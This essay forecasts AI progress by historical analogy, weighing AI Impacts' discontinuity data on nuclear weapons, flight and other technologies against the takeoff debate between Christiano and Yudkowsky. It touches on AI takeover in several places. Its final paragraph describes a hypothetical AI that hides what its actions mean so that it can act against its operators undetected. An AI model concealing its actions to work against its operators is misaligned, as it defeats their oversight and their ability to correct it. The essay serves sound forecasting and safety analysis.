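# Forecasting AI by historical analogy: nuclear weapons, flight and other precedents

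## How a jump in technology is measured: the case of nuclear weapons

Forecasting by historical analogy means judging how a new technology will develop from how older ones did. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) most want to know about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. There is no past case of AGI, so they use records of ships, explosives, aeroplanes and bridges, some of which go back centuries. They mostly look at whether each technology improved steadily or in sudden jumps, and the usual example of a jump is the nuclear weapon.

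A jump in AI would give people less warning. If AI improves by the continuation of existing processes, a forecaster can learn a lot by watching how fast its performance rises or how many workers it replaces. Katja Grace (2015), who leads the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that these indicators are much less informative if progress is abrupt. Jumps also affect who ends up with power, because the owner of the best system has competitors when the second-best system is nearly as good. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (first published in February 2018) says that for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, there would arguably have to be a large jump somewhere along the way. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that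 this seemed less likely.

AI Impacts was the first group to search the historical record systematically for sudden jumps in technology. Its founders came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and from the University of California there. They wanted a base rate, which is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, to use as a starting estimate for a new case. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Grace set aside the controversial question of whether AI capability will suddenly jump and asked how often any technology does. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the group at one point offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example of abrupt progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covered 38 trends by its last big update in April 2020, most of them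 picked because somebody suspected a jump.

### From a trend line to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lays out the steps for measuring a jump in technology. Most of the method consists of replacing the vague word "sudden" with a number of years.

The researchers first choose a metric, a quantity by which they can track progress. The choice affects whether they find a jump. Progress in cotton gins, the machines that strip seeds from cotton, could be measured by the pounds ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton or the number of injured workers, and a better gin can greatly improve one of these while barely changing another. People can also contrive a metric that jumps. The researchers' example is the weekly rate of seltzer delivery to Grace's street from one particular grocery shop, around the time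 her household found out that the shop had the cheapest seltzer. They excluded contrived metrics and metrics nobody cares about.

Next they extrapolate the past trend, nearly always as a straight line (the same amount of progress each year) or an exponential (the same percentage growth each year). In ambiguous cases they lean toward the exponential. They use the average rate between the first and last points of whatever stretch of history seems relevant, rather than fitting a line through all the points. If progress speeds up, they wait for a second fast step before treating the faster pace as the new normal.

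Then they convert the new advance into years of past progress and subtract the years that actually passed. In an example from AI Impacts, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new device now reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the arithmetic is the same, with doublings in place of units.

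Because of this subtraction, the method counts an advance as a discontinuity only if it puts the technology ahead of its trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress in an afternoon, the method records no discontinuity, because the technology has only caught up.

An advance counts as a discontinuity if it puts the metric at least ten years ahead of its past trend, and as a large discontinuity if it puts it at least one hundred years ahead. The imaginary device above falls just short of a large discontinuity. Where old data are sparse or noisy, a new point will often miss any trend line drawn through them. A researcher therefore also judged whether each case was a clear break from a well-formed trend, and those that were are called robust discontinuities.

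AI Impacts (2019) wrote these rules down in June 2019, after different people had spent several years working in slightly different ways. It first published the nuclear case, on its page on explosives, on 31 December 2014 and kept revising the page until December 2020, which is why slightly different numbers for the same jump are in circulation.

### Seven thousand years at once

The metric for explosives is the relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion of one unit of mass of another explosive. TNT has a factor of 1. If an explosive has a factor of 2, one kilogram of it matches the explosion of two kilograms of TNT.

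Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the story in round figures. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from a factor of around 0.5 to around 2. Then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons came in at about 4,500. (Strictly, that is the figure for Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.)

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so the old rate was one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 means multiplying by 2,250, which is about 11.1 doublings (log₂ 2,250). At the old rate, that would take about 5,600 years. Subtracting the few years that actually passed between the last chemical record and the bomb doesn't change the rounded figure.

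AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, because the fuller data show that rate to be slightly slower. The data run from gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful chemical explosive before the bomb, at 1.85 in 1942. That is fewer than two doublings in 1,142 years, or about one every 605 years. The step from 1.85 to 4,500 is 11.2 doublings, or about 6,800 years at that rate. Grace's own early estimate, in January 2015, was 6,000 years.

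The exact number of years is uncertain, but the finding that this was a large and robust discontinuity is about as firm as such findings get. The figure assumes an exponential trend. A straight line through the same two endpoints would put the jump at about 3.8 million years, because explosives had been gaining barely more than a thousandth of a point a year. Leaving out gunpowder also changes the answer, but AI Impacts tried both a linear trend and an exponential without that point and reports that the jump stays above three thousand years either way. The group acknowledges that it skipped many explosives between 800 and 1942, though these could hardly matter because the early ones all have factors of roughly 1 to 3. The comparison also understates the jump in one respect, since it uses the weight of the entire Fat Man bomb but only the weight of the explosive for chemical explosives.

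Progress did not slow down afterwards. By 1960, the best weapons were 5 million times as potent as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

### What the explosions cost

Power per kilogram matters a great deal to somebody who has to carry the explosive in an aeroplane, but Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, observed that energy per dollar is the better measure for somebody who just wants cheap explosions. Cost also matters for a theoretical reason. If a big improvement is in sight, people should be willing to spend money on reaching it until the expense offsets most of the gain. A theory of gradual progress based on this reasoning applies much more to value for money than to any technical property, so a jump in cost-effectiveness would be stronger evidence against it.

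AI Impacts put together these estimates, which it states in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

Building one more of the first nuclear bombs appears to have cost somewhat more than the same explosion in TNT, and with the development programme included the price was about ten times higher. Nuclear explosions became very cheap only later. AI Impacts concluded from this evidence, which it called weak, that nuclear weapons did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness at all, let alone produce a jump in it.

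Weak is right. The $16,800 goes back to an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney answered that it was about $25 million, and Purnell told him to see that they got their money's worth. Converted to 2014 dollars and divided by 20,000 tons, Sweeney's answer becomes the marginal cost of a nuclear explosion. (Grace's blog post on the subject gives the yield as 200 kilotons, ten times too much.)

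AI Impacts calculated the average cost per ton of explosive power by dividing $20 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project that built the bombs, by the 180,000 tons in the nine bombs made by the end of the 1946 tests. It treated the $20 billion as 2014 dollars, but its source, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, gives the figure in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes a figure of $26 billion, which is in 2014 dollars and raises the average to about $144,000 a ton. The average also depends heavily on the cutoff date. Brookings stops in August 1945, with four devices at $5 billion each. If each yielded 20 kilotons, the average would be $250,000 a ton.

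The TNT price of 44 cents a pound is labeled 1920, but its footnote cites congressional hearings on a 1918 spending bill, so the comparison uses a First World War price in place of a Second World War one. A more serious problem is that the price covers only the explosive. A conventional bomb also needs a casing, a fuse and a flight to the target, and it would take thousands of these bombs to match one nuclear weapon.

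J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, made this comparison in testimony to a group of senators, which JF Ptak Science Books (2019) reproduces. He used what he believed to be the Army's figure for the overall cost of delivering explosive, which works out at $10 a pound. At that rate, delivering 10,000 tons of TNT would cost $200 million. He said an atomic bomb with its delivery equipment would cost less "by an enormous factor". Senator Hart objected that many smaller bombs spread their destruction over a wider area. Oppenheimer replied that he had set the bomb's equivalent at 10,000 tons, below its real yield, partly to allow for this.

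Sweeney's $25 million bomb cost an eighth as much as the $200 million of delivered TNT, before adding the cost of the bomber. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project ($1.89 billion in the money of the time, by Brookings' count) among nine bombs gives $210 million each, about the same as the TNT. So the first nuclear weapons may have been much cheaper than TNT at the margin and about equal to it on average. Nobody can say whether an eightfold drop in cost would count as a discontinuity, because AI Impacts found no series of earlier prices from which to draw a trend. The drop is much smaller than the 2,400-fold gain in power per kilogram.

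### Why the first bomb was not a feeble one

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, tried to explain the jump, while warning that her guesses were speculative and that she was no expert. She began by noting that chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, which the electromagnetic force holds together. Nuclear weapons release energy from inside the atomic nucleus, where the much stronger nuclear force acts. Nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the highest chemical entry on her list, stores 142. The lowest nuclear entry, the decay of tritium, releases more than 580,000, and uranium in a breeder reactor releases about 80 million.

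That gap explains how effective nuclear weapons could become, but not why the first ones were already so effective. Grace gives the jet-propelled car as a counterexample. Jets can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the speed record only just beat the old ones, and jet cars then kept improving. The gap therefore leaves open why nobody first built a poor nuclear bomb, about as good as TNT, and improved it from there.

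Grace's answer is the chain reaction. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the amount of material at which each split causes, on average, one more. Above it, the number of splits grows with each generation, and an enormous number of nuclei split within a tiny fraction of a second. The critical mass depends on the material's shape and density and on what surrounds it. It is a threshold, meaning a level that must be reached on one metric before an advance counts at all on another. Below it, there is no explosion to improve on. Grace argued that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and had worked on them a little every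 year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, at some point, powerful ones.

AI Impacts' own data page is cooler about this part of the story. There the jump comes, at face value, from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no direct link to the chain reaction. The two accounts fit together well enough if the energy gap sets the height of the step and the critical mass removes the ramp. (The chain reaction also serves some writers as a model of AI that improves itself, but that analogy, as Grace noted, concerns a pile of uranium suddenly turning reactive and has nothing to do with the record of explosives.)

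In the comments under Grace's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed the claim that there was no ramp, arguing that nuclear weapons can be made almost arbitrarily weak. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium will tend to "fizzle", because the chain reaction starts too early and blows the device apart before it releases much energy, and the yield may stay below a kiloton. The American Davy Crockett had a yield equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. If no such weak weapon came before the first test in 1945, Gwern suggested, this may have been because a full bomb was not much harder to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military had no use for a weak one.

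A commenter in the same thread conceded the point about total yield but defended the one about power per kilogram, which is what the metric measures. The Davy Crockett was weak, but its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so its relative effectiveness factor was above 400. That is about a tenth of Fat Man's and still more than two hundred times that of the best chemical explosive. Even a fizzle, in which a bomb as heavy as Fat Man yielded only half a kiloton, would score over 100. Gwern is right that physics does not forbid a nuclear bomb no more powerful per kilogram than TNT, but it would have to be a remarkably bad one. The commenter also raised what seems to me the better question, whether a weak bomb would have been much easier for the United States to build in 1945, since the possibility of a weak bomb hardly matters if it would have cost as much as a strong one.

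Physicists came to think nuclear weapons plausible only around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 percent of a year's national output on them. (Grace gives this as $19 billion in the money of the time, a slip for $1.9 billion.) Explosives had improved slowly for a millennium before this spending and improved enormously after it. It would be odd if the spending had nothing to do with the jump, but according to the physical explanation, the jump would have been just as large without it.

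Grace offered a couple of ways to connect the two. First, if toothpaste is sold only in large buckets, people will buy a bucket and think it a good deal, but if small tubes are also on sale, the same bucket looks like a waste. Nuclear weapons were likewise available only on a large scale, so a government that wanted any had to spend a huge amount. Second, by the time anyone understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge effort, so there was no long period of small budgets and small results.

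Grace also suggested that the bombs could perhaps have been very cheap, but that the United States, being at war, kept paying to have them sooner until they cost about as much as ordinary explosives. Brookings' breakdown of the spending gives this some support. The three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium by three different methods at once, took about 53 percent of the money, while the Los Alamos laboratory, where the scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Haste would also explain why the average bomb cost about the same as Oppenheimer's figure for delivered TNT, although a match between two such rough numbers could easily be luck. In Grace's account, it is still a coincidence that the discovery came just before the largest war in history.

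Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, later gave scarcity and hurry a larger role. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, he argued that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and that the atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows of. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many of the practical problems before they tested the basic principle. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that either critical mass or the difficulty of getting the material would have been enough to make a weaker test device pointless, and that Little Boy, the crude and inefficient uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, was already far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa conceded that this was a fair point, but noted that Little Boy used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched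 uranium, which he considered a strong reason to avoid trial and error.

Korzekwa compared nuclear weapons with the laser. By his estimate, the laser's physical advantage over earlier light sources was at least as large as that of nuclear over chemical explosives, and the first useful laser was about as simple as Little Boy. Yet the first laser of all was not much use. Trying again cost little, so nobody needed to get it right the first time. If Korzekwa is right, a large physical advantage is not enough to make the first version of a technology useful, and the expense of early failures also matters.

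## The case that AI will improve gradually, as most technologies did

The case for gradual progress starts with AI Impacts' finding that 26 of its 38 trends had no large robust discontinuity. The other 12, or 32 percent, had at least one, and ten events caused all of these discontinuities. The events were the first nuclear weapons, the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun that Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any earlier material. Another 53 events caused smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too messy to judge clearly.

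Some celebrated inventions did less than their reputation suggests. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin advanced ginning by perhaps 10 to 25 years, but two obscure earlier gins look like far bigger jumps, if the old figures are right. Particle accelerator energy and transatlantic cable capacity both grew smoothly. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, contained a discontinuity.

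The 32 percent is a loose upper bound, because an ordinary trend should jump less often than one that somebody already suspected of a jump. The trends also overlap. Three of the 12 are different ways of measuring the world's tallest structure, and the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for all three. (One bias runs the other way: for some trends the researchers checked only a short stretch of history, and they may have missed jumps outside it.)

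The figure also covers a trend's whole recorded history, which for buildings means thousands of years. In any given year, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large robust discontinuity. That rate is low partly because many of those years saw hardly any progress. On average, large robust discontinuities supplied 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Someone who expects AI to pass human level eventually should therefore start with a probability nearer to 14 percent than to one in a thousand that it will do so in a jump.

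Grace concluded in April 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Two years earlier, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of any size. The examples people suggested kept turning out to be smooth, which she had taken as a sign that jumps were rare. The researchers then received better suggestions and came across many jumps where they weren't looking for any. By calculating more systematically, they also found others that nobody would notice by eye.

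Jumps also often began a period of faster growth. Growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The method may explain part of this link, because it projects the old rate until there is a second fast step, so the first step of any sudden speed-up tends to count as a jump. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect more fast progress.

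### A less selected sample

Grace wanted to know what a more random sample of trends would look like. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied jumps in ship size, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which its editors had probably not chosen for their jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 had jumped and another 13 might have.

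Sempere called 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the list): aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR (a technique for copying DNA). He then assumed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules. This leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent.

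A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group's 32 percent is the share of promising cases that survived a check against data, while Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that look promising in the first place. Of the eight technologies that appeared in both projects, Sempere had rated seven as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven, or 43 percent. Taking 43 percent of 24 percent gives about 10 percent again. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though seven technologies is a very small sample.

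The researcher also worried that some entries on the list are whole fields, such as robotics, while others are single products, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare. The rate for a single technology should then be much lower. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 percent of each. Medium-sized jumps were more common among the broad entries (29 percent) than the narrow ones (10 percent).

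For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump from 10 percent to 30, and the yearly chance, for a technology that does jump, from 1 percent to 2. He admitted he had no principled way of choosing the new figures. One of his reasons for raising them was that the language model GPT-3 had perhaps been a jump. Commenters disputed this because its developer, OpenAI, had scaled up earlier models along a known curve. Over 20 years, Sempere's general figures imply about a 2 percent chance of a large robust jump, and his figures for AI imply about 10 percent. Gradual progress is more likely on either set of figures, but 10 percent is a high chance for an event that could shift power on a large scale.

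### Why value should move more smoothly than speed or size

A base rate doesn't explain why jumps are rare. AI Impacts offered a reason in its 2018 review of AGI, which examined 11 arguments that AGI would be an exception among technologies. The group found none convincing but considered the question open.

Its usual reply was that other technologies share the feature said to make AI special, and they seldom progressed in jumps. For example, a developer that has built one AGI can cheaply run a huge number of copies. A new audio player can also be copied cheaply, but it changes little because slightly worse players are already running on everybody's machines. Similarly, AI that helps to improve AI would create a feedback loop, but the world is full of feedback loops, and very few run far or fast enough to dominate everything else. These replies depend on jumps being rare, so they became somewhat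 weaker when Grace found more jumps.

The group's economic argument, which depends less on the count, is that people spend on a visible gain until they have used up most of it. The same reasoning led Grace to look at the cost of nuclear weapons. The group uses it to reply to the objection that smooth technical progress can still bring a sudden benefit, as when a slightly better boat makes it possible to reach the next island.

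AI Impacts gave the example of a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Suppose that current guns reach 100 metres a second, and that extra speed helps only slightly below the threshold. Manufacturers would then work on a gun that fast even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce as an ordinary one.

Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and one with five times the bullet speed costs $9,500. The faster gun is as useful as a hundred ordinary guns, so its buyer pays the equivalent of $95 for each. The fivefold jump in bullet speed has improved value for money by only about 5 percent.

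If the argument is right, technical features can improve suddenly while a technology's value grows gradually, as may have happened with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts noted that the argument was theoretical and that it didn't know how well the evidence supported it.

The argument also depends on people foreseeing the gain. Physicists understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, so nobody would have spent in proportion to the value of a material that superconducts at 90. The gun example depends on each fast gun staying expensive. Software costs a lot to develop and very little to copy, so if an AI breakthrough were expensive to find and cheap to run, competition could pass much of the gain on to users soon afterwards.

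The 38 trends allow a rough test. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but not the point of the activity, from measures of performance, which come close to the point. For example, a ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day is a measure of performance.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
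|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The difference is large and in the direction the economic argument implies, but it rests on only six performance trends. The figure for features is inflated by four overlapping measures of structure height, which together contain at least 20 discontinuities. Records of buildings also go back thousands of years, which leaves more time for jumps. The researchers had little evidence on value for money, which matters most to the argument, beyond their weak evidence on explosives. They found no clear jump in the price of books, but they distrusted those data too.

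I find the individual cases more persuasive than the averages. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile, but its shells were small and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

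Printing is a harder case for gradualists, who expect each powerful AI system to follow slightly weaker ones that already matter. In a debate over historical jumps, one commenter accepted that printing was a real jump and attributed it partly to neglect. Copying about 50,000 manuscripts a year took some 25,000 person-years of labour, and presumably far less effort went into improving the process. AI is not neglected today, so by this reasoning its value is less likely to jump than the value of books was.

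### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, turned the gradualist view into a testable forecast. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

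*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's argument for gradual progress. Anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and that one would still have been impressive. If some future AI can make the economy grow by 100 percent a year, there should first be a weaker AI that makes it grow by, say, 50 percent. Christiano thought the gap between the two would probably last years. As a historical precedent, he cited British economic output, which followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

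People often call this forecast a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world radically before anyone built AGI. Progress in Tom Davidson's model is gradual in the same sense, but very fast. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

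*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) tests Christiano's rule against estimates of past world output. It looks for cases where output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number, and finds two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had not doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period. Growth most likely also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

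The rule has held for 5,000 years, including through the Industrial Revolution. But people who compare AI to earlier transformations tend to name agriculture as well as industry, and agriculture was probably an exception to the rule. Estimates for such early dates are extremely sparse, so I would not put much weight on the exceptions from that period, or on how smooth the rest of it looks.

World output may also be a poor gauge of progress in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and hardly affect world output until just before it takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that AI supplies 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Starting from 100, total output goes to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year without first doubling over a four-year period.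 Christiano's forecast fails, although AI's output grew exponentially with no discontinuity.

His forecast therefore depends both on smooth technical progress and on the slightly weaker systems being useful and widespread enough to have an early, visible effect on the economy.

### Electricity and the delay between invention and effect

A separate argument is that even if AI itself improves suddenly, its effects could still be gradual because people take time to put a technology to use. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, adopting them, and spreading AI through the economy, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

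"Normal" here includes technologies as important as electricity. Factories began using electric power in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't take off until the 1920s. *We're in 1905*, an essay that compares AI with electricity, explains the delay with the research of the economist Paul David. The motors already worked well by the 1890s, but factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old building, with its several storeys and its central shaft that drove the machines by belts. They gained little as long as they kept this layout. Electricity's share of power rose from 5 percent in 1900 to 53 percent in 1920 and 78 percent in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*.

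This precedent is better evidence for a long delay than for a smooth rise. David and his colleague Gavin Wright found that productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity would double in about 47 years at the first rate and in about 14 at the second.

Individuals are taking up AI quickly. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. But using a chatbot in an unchanged job is much like putting an electric motor in a steam-age factory. In September, Lambert's *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life."

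The best reply to the electricity precedent is that AI might do the adapting itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, so people had to do it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argued that the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a human can, including managing other AIs. If it can, it could also plan the kind of reorganisation that took factory owners a generation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that how AI will affect the process of innovation is a crucial and still open question. A technology that speeds up research could shorten the later stages as well as the first.

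I think this reply works against any forecast that assumes AI will take 40 years just because electricity did. It is weaker against delays that aren't caused by a shortage of intelligence. For example, clinical trials take years partly because of regulation and safety risks, which a cleverer drug designer doesn't remove.

Narayanan has since made this position more explicitly conditional. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as a possible cause. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

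In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. The three plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

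## The case that AI will jump, as flight and nuclear weapons did

Aeroplanes improved steadily by one measure, but their airspeed record jumped in 1956. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers the official records from 1903 to 1976 and reports only one discontinuity, equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. It happened when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record by roughly 300 miles an hour. The record had risen by an average of 16 miles an hour a year before that flight, and it rose by an average of 129 a year from then until 1965.

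Transatlantic travel sped up very differently. For about eighty years passenger liners got slightly faster as their owners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown, competing for a newspaper's cash prize, flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend, because it was about 80 knots faster than the ships, which would have gained less than a quarter of a knot a year at the rate AI Impacts used.

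### How a threshold turns steady progress into a jump

Grace explained how both records can be true of the same machines. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners did not average until 1909. If it could have held that speed across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first planes flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Until planes had that range, their speed did not count in the Atlantic record. Meanwhile, their speed was improving much faster than that of ships. When planes could finally cross the ocean, 16 years of gains in speed were added to the record in a single day.

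A threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is improving faster than the old one and overtakes it before reaching the threshold. If planes had gained range sooner, they would have entered the record at about the speed of a ship.

The first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, with a tighter link between range and speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start and then coasts like a thrown ball, so it needs a high launch speed to travel far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about 5 kilometres a second, which carries it across the ocean at about 7,000 knots, the figure Grace also gives. The record for aircraft was about 290 knots, so any ballistic missile that could cross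 the Atlantic had to be more than twenty times as fast.

The Soviet R-7 missile reached around 10,000 knots in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that this jump in speed equaled about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Year | Craft | Speed across the Atlantic (knots) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 | 10 |
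| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 (missile, weapons only) | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

Both large jumps in the table came with the arrival of a new kind of machine. Once planes competed with other planes, no advance put them more than 25 years ahead. AI Impacts took the 1919 flight as support for the idea that jumps come with fundamental changes in technology. It also saw weak support for the idea that jumps come in metrics that get little attention, since progress was smoothest while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband.

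According to Grace, someone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes could have foreseen the missile's jump, because weapons would take far less time to deliver once rockets had the range. She calculated that the travel time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

Such a forecast requires knowing where the threshold is. People knew how wide the Atlantic was, but nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do scientific research without help, for example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in a comment that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces. He wrote that smooth trends may well underlie the jumps, and that people who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could use those trends to predict when the jumps would come, but nobody has had that experience.

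### The dispute over the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that AI will jump. In his exchange with Christiano, published as a transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected the world economy to keep growing at its ordinary rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He accepted Christiano's premise that slightly worse systems come before powerful ones. His objection was to the next step, that a slightly worse system has a slightly smaller effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, he said, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". (They had flown gliders, which are precursors of a sort, though a glider with no engine was not going to carry anyone to the next town.)

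He claimed more generally that a precursor may have 95 percent of the technology and much less than 10 percent of the impact. He asked which company had 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value, and which cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These rhetorical questions weaken Christiano's position less than they seem to, because his forecast concerns performance and value, and he told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about shares of the technology.

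Yudkowsky also described thresholds that an AI might meet in its environment. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can conceal 95 percent of what its actions mean. It will do nothing, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can conceal everything will act, so an improvement of a few percentage points changes the behaviour completely. As with the Atlantic, progress on one metric has no visible effect until the metric reaches a certain level.

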